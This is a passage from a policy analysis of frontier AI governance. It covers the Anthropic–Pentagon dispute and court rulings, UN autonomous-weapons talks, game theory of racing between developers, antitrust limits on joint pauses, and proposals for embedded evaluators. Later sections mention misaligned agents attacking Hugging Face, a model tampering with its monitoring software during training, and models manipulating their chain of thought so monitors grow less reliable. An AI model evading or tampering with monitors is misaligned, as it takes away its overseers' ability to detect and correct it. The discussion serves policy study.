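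Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

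Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon's case was partly about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If so, their objection is understandable, since a commander might have to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to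 that use.

In a memo justifying the designation, Michael also called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product, which it knew better than its customer did. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

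### OpenAI's terms

As Anthropic lost its government business, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater". His memo is weak evidence about the deal's terms because OpenAI was a rival that had just won Anthropic's customer.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order required all Pentagon AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. If OpenAI accepted the clause, the law determines what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models, and any safety layer operates within those legal limits. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited two uses even where they were legal.

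Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired senior officers, former judges and technology trade associations also filed briefs for Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws.

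| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement statute from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Main reasoning | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, without due process | The defence secretary may weigh the risks of a new technology |
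| Next step | Government's options not settled by this ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The judges disagreed about how seriously to take the fear of sabotage. The California court found that Anthropic has no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the government had largely abandoned its claims about backdoor access. The government's remaining complaint was that Anthropic could not be trusted because it had criticised the Pentagon in the press. The court held that this could not justify such broad penalties, though it agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

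The appeals court focused on how Anthropic designs its models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic could in principle do this without a backdoor, by training a new model to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests models before using them, so the risk depends largely on whether testing would reveal such a refusal.

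At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce its limits. A written limit alone is hard to enforce against a military customer, but building the limit into the model gives the customer more reason to fear that the model will fail in an emergency. Disclosing every built-in refusal would help, though the customer would still have to trust that the list was complete.

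Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

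*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work from Claude to other models. Anthropic kept its two limits, but they do not bind the suppliers that take over the work. Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newer technology. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

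### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could change what "all lawful uses" means. If the United States joined a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, the clause would exclude those weapons whichever company supplied the model.

No such treaty is close. The expert group that the founders welcomed in 2017 was still working on the subject in 2026. In 2023 CCW members asked the group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

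Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of formal negotiations in 2027. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the states aimed to have a draft protocol ready by the end of that year. The CCW already has five protocols, including one on blinding laser weapons.

The proposal failed at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

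The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an agreement. Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, a question they also left open in 2023. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it contained no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

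The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule. But like the treaty banning nuclear weapons, it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

### Where the developers stand

No frontier developer appears to have publicly backed a binding treaty in these talks. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials met in New York to call for negotiations. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists no AI companies among the sponsors, which were six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross committee, The Elders (a group of former world leaders) and the institute itself.

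Musk has more at stake than he did in 2017, because the Pentagon is now an xAI customer and a treaty could restrict what the Pentagon does. This does not mean he opposes a treaty.

Anthropic has come closest to arguing for general limits. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons and called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. But the company's dispute with the Pentagon was about its terms for selling Claude. Its refusal did not require other developers to refuse, or other countries to restrict their armed forces.

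### Should vendors set the limits?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the military fights, rather than "unelected tech executives". This is a strong argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Google's reversal shows how easily a company can abandon a limit that the public has come to rely on. A company could also set worse limits than Anthropic's, such as refusing to support an ally that its owner dislikes.

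The main reply is that elected governments have not yet written adequate rules. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location data, purchase records and social media posts on millions of people. In the past it lacked the staff to combine them into a profile of each person, so the law had less need to forbid it. An AI system could do this cheaply, and "all lawful uses" might then permit something that legislators never considered. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology backed Anthropic in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026).

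Some existing laws apply to military and surveillance uses of AI. The US Constitution limits government searches, and the laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. The dispute is about whether these rules are specific enough for AI. Most governments at the Geneva conference thought they were too general for AI weapons.

Hegseth's argument is also a better case for letting Congress set the limits than for leaving them to the Pentagon. The Pentagon is the customer the limits would restrict, so if it alone decides which to accept, it is largely regulating itself. A statute would answer his objection to unelected executives and would apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

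Until there is such a statute, a company's refusal to sell for certain uses seems reasonable as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which undercuts his claim that Anthropic had a veto. It also means that Anthropic's refusal could do little to prevent the uses it objected to. The case for overriding a vendor would be stronger if only one company had a model the military badly needed, because its refusal would be much closer to a veto.

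## The arguments for voluntary commitments and for binding rules

A limit that one company sets for itself does not stop its rivals from doing what it refuses to do, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. Supporters of binding rules consider this the main reason for them. Supporters of voluntary commitments answer that legislators act late, set the wrong limits and struggle to correct them, and that a treaty would bind only the countries that join it.

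### Speed

Companies can agree on limits much faster than legislatures can. When the Biden administration announced the first White House commitments, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a technology policy institute, argued that "soft law" of this kind was quicker to create and refine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and notes that in four years, AI models have gone from hardly being able to produce a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The White House Accord took about a week to arrange, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since at least 2017 without starting to negotiate a treaty.

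But the Accord was quick partly because it left the hard questions undecided. It set no capability limit, and the signatories accepted their first deadlines only in December. The slowness of legislation is also a reason to start legislating early. If a law takes three years to pass, a government that waits to see whether pledges work will have no law for three years after they fail. Speed is therefore a good argument for voluntary commitments as a stopgap, which is how the companies described their 2023 promises.

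### Knowing where the limits belong

The Center for Data Innovation also wanted policymakers to work with the industry's experts because those experts are closest to the technology. This argument has force because developers are often the first to discover that a threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic, for example, downgraded its 2023 threshold for self-replication after a year. If legislators had copied that threshold into a statute, every developer might have had to pay for safeguards that Anthropic itself considered unnecessary.

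Developers know the most about what their models can do, but that knowledge does not settle how much danger the public should accept, and they have a financial stake in the answer. An unnamed antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that the major developers had already proved that their incentives do not lead them to avoid risks to society, and recommended regulating them in advance.

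Governments can also require companies to share what they know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, based on evidence that manufacturers must submit. The agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost, who compared six ways of governing AI, rated the FDA's accountability as strong and described frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six in design.

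It is unclear how far the FDA's success would carry over to frontier models. Most of the devices are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess, and it had authorised no device based on generative AI. Rost also offers two explanations for weak oversight at the frontier, but six cases are too few to tell them apart. The arrangements may be weak because the companies designed them, or oversight may get harder as AI systems exceed the abilities of the people checking them. A statute would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

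The outside evaluators that Anthropic has invited in face a similar difficulty. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and predicts that an evaluator on a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one. This is a fair worry, but it applies to public regulators too, since few governments could match the salary, and a legal right to demand answers doesn't give inspectors the expertise to judge them.

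### Ease of revision

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits. Londoño argues that a government that regulates in response to each new model will face pressure to regulate more harshly when the next one arrives.

Amodei has defended Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy on similar grounds. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including that it had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to this complaint as a claim that the company needed flexibility.

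But a company can use the same flexibility to correct a bad threshold or to drop an inconvenient one, and outsiders often cannot tell which it has done. Binding rules can also be flexible. When a device will keep changing after it goes on sale, the FDA lets its maker submit a plan for those changes in advance. The EU takes a similar approach to general-purpose AI, putting the duties in a statute and much of the detail in a code of practice.

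The details of most rules should change as people learn more, but supporters of red lines want them to be difficult to revise. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be much weaker if a defence ministry could amend it whenever a new system looked reliable.

### Falling behind countries that do not join

A treaty slows down only its members. If only cautious countries join, the reckless ones may end up with the most powerful AI. The Trump administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. Amodei wants slower development, but he too rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

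This is a good argument against a treaty that leaves out a major AI power, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary limits, because an American company that keeps a pledge slows down just as much as one that obeys a law. Anyone who takes the risk seriously should want limits that also cover China, or limits mild enough that the leading country can keep its lead.

Shlomit Wagman, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that no government can credibly restrain its own companies unless China and the other major AI powers make a comparable commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports a different view, which he finds in Amodei's essay: the United States has other ways to slow China down, and its lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. How much caution is possible depends on the size of that lead. A six-week delay uses up little of it, but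 a ban lasting several years might use up all of it.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Competition is usually the main argument against relying on companies' promises. Amodei argues that it can also push companies towards safety, which he calls the "race to the top". A leading company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still succeed commercially. It publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and its analyses of risk, which help the public judge the whole industry. People who value the practice then prefer to work for the company or buy from it, and its rivals adopt the practice to compete.

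Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited from thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost every time, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did.

Anthropic has also made sacrifices. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei cited the company's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away firms under Chinese control. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but the evidence that its rivals followed its lead is mixed. Other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but they had promised governments at Seoul that they would. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators shortly before the Accord called for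 outside auditors, though by then the White House was involved.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company leading the field can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, so its rivals copy both. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low. He also slightly doubts the hiring evidence, since somebody who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices.

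Another weakness is that recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can read a company's risk report but have little idea how well it protects its model weights. Rivals can also lower their standards when a leading company does. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, other developers lost one reason to make such a promise.

### The Accord as an alternative to waiting

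David Sacks presented the Accord as companies taking responsibility. The practical argument for it is that it is better than waiting for an international agreement. The signatories can hire auditors and build controls now, whereas governments have not begun to negotiate international red lines and might never finish. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also calls the document a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

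The Accord looks good compared with doing nothing, but there are other options. Governments can negotiate while companies hire auditors, and Congress could pass a law without any foreign country's consent. The Accord also covers only six American companies, so it cannot restrain developers elsewhere, which is the purpose of an international agreement.

Even sympathetic observers want more than a promise. Londoño of the Cato Institute thinks a voluntary testing framework that the government does not publish will not reassure anyone. Reassurance matters to companies as well as to the public, because each company must decide how to act without knowing what its rivals will do.

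### Why rivals race

Wagman makes the competition argument for binding rules. She calls restraint by one company alone "a strategic liability", because a company that slows down while a rival does not loses ground. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell and her co-authors, makes a similar argument. It describes competition on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest.

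A game with two companies shows how this happens. Each chooses to hold back or to race without knowing the other's choice. A higher number means a better outcome for the company, counting everything it cares about, including profit and its own share of any damage.

| One company's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

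If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, which makes it the "dominant" strategy. The rival faces the same numbers, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

More trust would not help. Even a company that was certain its rival would hold back would race, because racing would give it 4 instead of 3. A joint pledge with no consequences for breaking it does not change these payoffs.

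Now suppose that a law imposes a penalty of 2 for racing, and that the regulator detects racing with probability *p*. The expected penalty is 2*p*, so racing is worth 4 − 2*p* if the rival holds back and 1 − 2*p* if the rival races. Holding back is worth 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is better in both exactly when *p* > ½. If the regulator detects three cases in four, racing is worth 2.5 or −0.5, and both companies hold back. If it detects only one in four, racing is worth 3.5 or 0.5, and both still race.

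Racing always brings an advantage of 1 in this game, so a law deters racing if the penalty times the chance of detection is greater than 1. A regulator that catches one offender in ten would need a penalty of more than 10. Heavier penalties can make up for weak inspection only up to a point, because a company cannot lose more than it has.

Voluntary commitments could also work here if something other than a law changed the payoffs. The race to the top would do so if restraint attracted enough staff and customers. With a bonus of 1.5 for holding back, a company whose rival held back would get 4.5 for holding back and 4 for racing. If its rival raced, it would get 1.5 for holding back and 1 for racing. Both companies would therefore hold back. But recruits may reward a careful company only while its rival is racing. The bonus would then disappear when both held back, so each company would rather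 race against a careful rival, and the likely result would be one careful company and one racer.

Repetition might help too. Suppose the companies play the game many times, and if either cheats, both race from then on. The cheater gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If there is a one-half chance of another round each time, the cheater can expect one more round on average, so it would lose 2 to gain 1 and does better by not cheating. This may be the best theoretical case for voluntary commitments, but it assumes that the companies notice cheating and that there is a later round. A company that automated its research first might gain a lead that nobody could close, which would make the first round the only one that mattered.

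### When racing is dangerous to the racer

In the first game, a company does best by racing alone. That assumption may be wrong if a hurried developer is likely to lose control of its own model. Suppose the danger reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| One company's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
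| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a company now gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing. Neither company gains by switching when both hold back, so mutual restraint is stable without any penalty. Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing, so holding back is better once *q* exceeds ½. Credible assurance, for example from inspectors both companies trust, could therefore be enough without a law that punishes racing, though a law could provide the assurance.

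### Which game are the companies in?

Much of the dispute between supporters of voluntary and binding rules depends on this question, even when neither side mentions game theory. Many of the usual arguments do not settle it. Wagman's point that a company loses ground by slowing down alone is true in both games. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk argues that no developer paused in response to the 2023 pause letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. That explanation also fits both games.

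Whether a company is in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what it would do if it knew that its rivals were holding back. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". If so, Anthropic is in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same thing, since it would benefit if its rivals believed it and held back. Actions with downsides for the company, such as admitting evaluators who could expose a broken promise, are better evidence.

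Amodei (2026) gives a reason to think that racing is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on other people, so it changes a company's choice only if the company bears enough of the cost itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Strong liability law could therefore move companies from the first game to the second, which is one reason to care whether new AI laws would weaken it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that new laws should not weaken liability, but adds that liability alone is not enough.

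People who think the dangers are remote will tend to see the race between companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which only penalties work, but they may also see little reason to impose penalties. People who expect that a company would harm itself by racing have more reason to hope that verification will be enough.

### How antitrust law constrains a joint slowdown

To give each other assurance, companies have to discuss what they will and will not build. In the United States, competitors who agree on such limits may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

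Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company could still face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

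The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and tells its rivals. The rivals then stop work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
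|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor under a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | The developers, under terms that bind them all | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed, so the pauses most likely to work also carry the most antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter much more modest cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing.

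Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier*. They argue that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

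The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to an agreement between rivals. Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of such an agreement, but the case shows that companies can be sued over very little coordination.

### What government permission would change

Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests.

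The government could give several kinds of permission:

- **Guidance or a review letter.** The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain which kinds of cooperation it would accept. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general could still act, and so could private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.
- **An exemption.** Congress could protect specified agreements from antitrust claims. Companies could then agree on limits and inspect each other with much less legal risk.
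- **A legal duty to stop.** Congress could require every frontier developer to stop at certain capability thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely in the near term.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, offers an example from another industry of the government permitting companies to cooperate. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who wants to use voluntary agreements under the act so that defence suppliers can work together on shortages, or "essentially collude". There, the government identifies the problem and brings the companies together, whereas Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the safety conversations.

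Many people are suspicious of the request. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions and new regulations at the same time, though Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

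The game helps to explain the suspicion. Its first table could also describe two shops deciding whether to keep their prices high. Both do better if neither cuts prices, but antitrust law stops them from agreeing to this because their customers benefit when they compete. The table includes only the companies' payoffs, so it doesn't show whether the public would gain from mutual restraint. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

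Permission to talk would be enough to stop two companies racing only in an assurance game, where each wants to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a waiver that covered only conversations would leave both companies racing. They would also need permission to penalise cheats, or a government to do it for them.

### Where the model breaks down

The real contest has more than two players, and trust becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose that in the assurance game one company racing is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, and that each company is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others. A company with one rival can be 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Each of the six signatories of the Accord has five rivals in the group, and the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With seven rivals,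 the chance falls to 48 percent, which is below one half, so each company would race even though each of its rivals was probably willing to hold back.

A penalty also has to apply to every player. If a law in the first game deters one company but does not cover the other, the covered company holds back and gets 0 while the other races and gets 4. The fear of falling behind in this way is why supporters of national laws often want a treaty as well.

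Companies also disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose that a lone racer has some chance of a disaster that turns its gain of 4 into a loss of 4. A company that puts the chance at one in four expects a payoff of 2, as in the assurance game. A company that puts it at one in twenty expects 3.6, which is better than the 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried company can predict this, so it races too, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. One optimistic company can therefore undo an arrangement that relies on assurance alone. The penalty of 2 would still stop both companies if the regulator detected racing more than half the time.

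The game also treats racing as all or nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without waiting for every rival to do the same. Neither table predicts this if their rivals were racing. They probably did so because a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than leaving the race.

The weakest assumption in the case for binding rules is that the regulator punishes only companies that race. If a vague law also leads it to punish careful companies by mistake, with probability *f*, holding back costs 2*f* on average, and the law deters racing only if *p* − *f* is greater than ½. A regulator that catches 70 percent of racers but also penalises 30 percent of careful companies would not deter racing, because the difference is only 0.4. Both companies would keep racing and pay fines as well. A law could also be precise but ban the wrong thing. If it stopped harmless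 research, mutual restraint would be worth less than 3, and if that value fell below 1, even companies that obeyed the law would have been better off in the race.

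## Common limits on AI capability proposed by Anthropic and OpenAI

Between September and December 2026, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that every frontier developer would share. Under the companies' own safety frameworks, each developer chooses its threshold and judges whether it has reached it. A shared limit that outsiders could check would give each company some assurance that its rivals were holding back too. The proposals would pace development rather than set a fixed red line, so a developer would wait at some level of capability until a condition was met and then continue.

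### Embedded evaluators and coordination

Amodei set out a three-step plan in his September essay. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at that point were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

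The first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, a team from an outside body such as METR with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess how well aligned its models are. They would also examine the training process, which an outside tester who receives a finished model cannot do. If a model tampered with its monitoring software halfway through training and the developer fixed the problem before release, the outside tester might never hear about it, but an embedded evaluator could read the incident reports and question the staff.

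Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and he asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, mainly because of the antitrust problem. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. The steps need not happen in order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

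### How Altman, Hassabis and Musk responded

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all publicly supported the September essay. Altman followed with a longer statement, which Kanchwala reports in detail in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman accepted that pacing means going more slowly than a company could, but insisted that it does not mean stopping. He also said that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies justified recklessness.

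Altman also wanted safeguards to cover training as well as release, and pointed to OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning runs. He was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", which is a weaker commitment than giving outsiders the same access as employees. Amodei wanted the government's help so that American companies could coordinate, while Altman thought the clearest need for government help was international.

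Hassabis and Musk expressed support without committing Google DeepMind or xAI to anything specific. Seventeen days after the essay, however, Google and xAI signed the White House Accord. Amodei considers the steps advocated in the accord similar to his own first step.

### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined US legislation based on five principles. He also described several of Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time.

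| Principle | What it would mean | What Anthropic already does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Developers must assess the risks of their models | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Outsiders test the models and audit the companies | Commissions a yearly review of its procedures, and outside reviews of some Risk Reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer must admit them | Has begun working with them |
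| A speed limit on self-improvement | A much stronger model must wait before it helps to build its successor | Has a duty to delay in two situations, for no fixed period |
| Pacing the frontier | Capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

The embedded evaluators are the clearest example of Anthropic adopting a principle before any law requires it. Its Risk Reports come close to meeting the first principle, though Anthropic can change the rules for them. Amodei would also give the government the power to block risky training, which companies cannot do through voluntary commitments.

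He wants the law to be a minimum. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas.

The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The wait would hardly affect ordinary progress but would greatly slow runaway progress. Suppose a company takes 150 days to build each new model. A 60-day wait might delay the company little, because human researchers and older models can carry on in the meantime. Now suppose AI has cut the time to ten days, but only when the newest model does the work. Without a wait, the company could produce 36 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait, each generation would take at least 70 days, so the company could produce only five.

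Legislators would have to define "much stronger" carefully, because if the wait applied only when a model was far better than its predecessor, a company could train a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. Anthropic avoids a similar problem in its own policy by comparing new models with those of 2023. The wait would also end on schedule even if nobody had learned anything useful, so much of its value depends on how evaluators use the time and whether the government is willing to intervene.

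### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants shared safety bars

In *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's September essay, Pachocki (2026) argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had shared standards. He also wanted commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to evolve into "widely mandated safety bars", so he seems to have wanted more than voluntary pledges. He suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars.

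Pachocki says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that defenders will need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

His main worry is that developers are losing their best way to monitor a model's intentions. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI rewards a model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the written reasoning. Training therefore gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning, and a monitor can look for one there.

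Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tool use and work with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so they can no longer keep the reasoning fully separate.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
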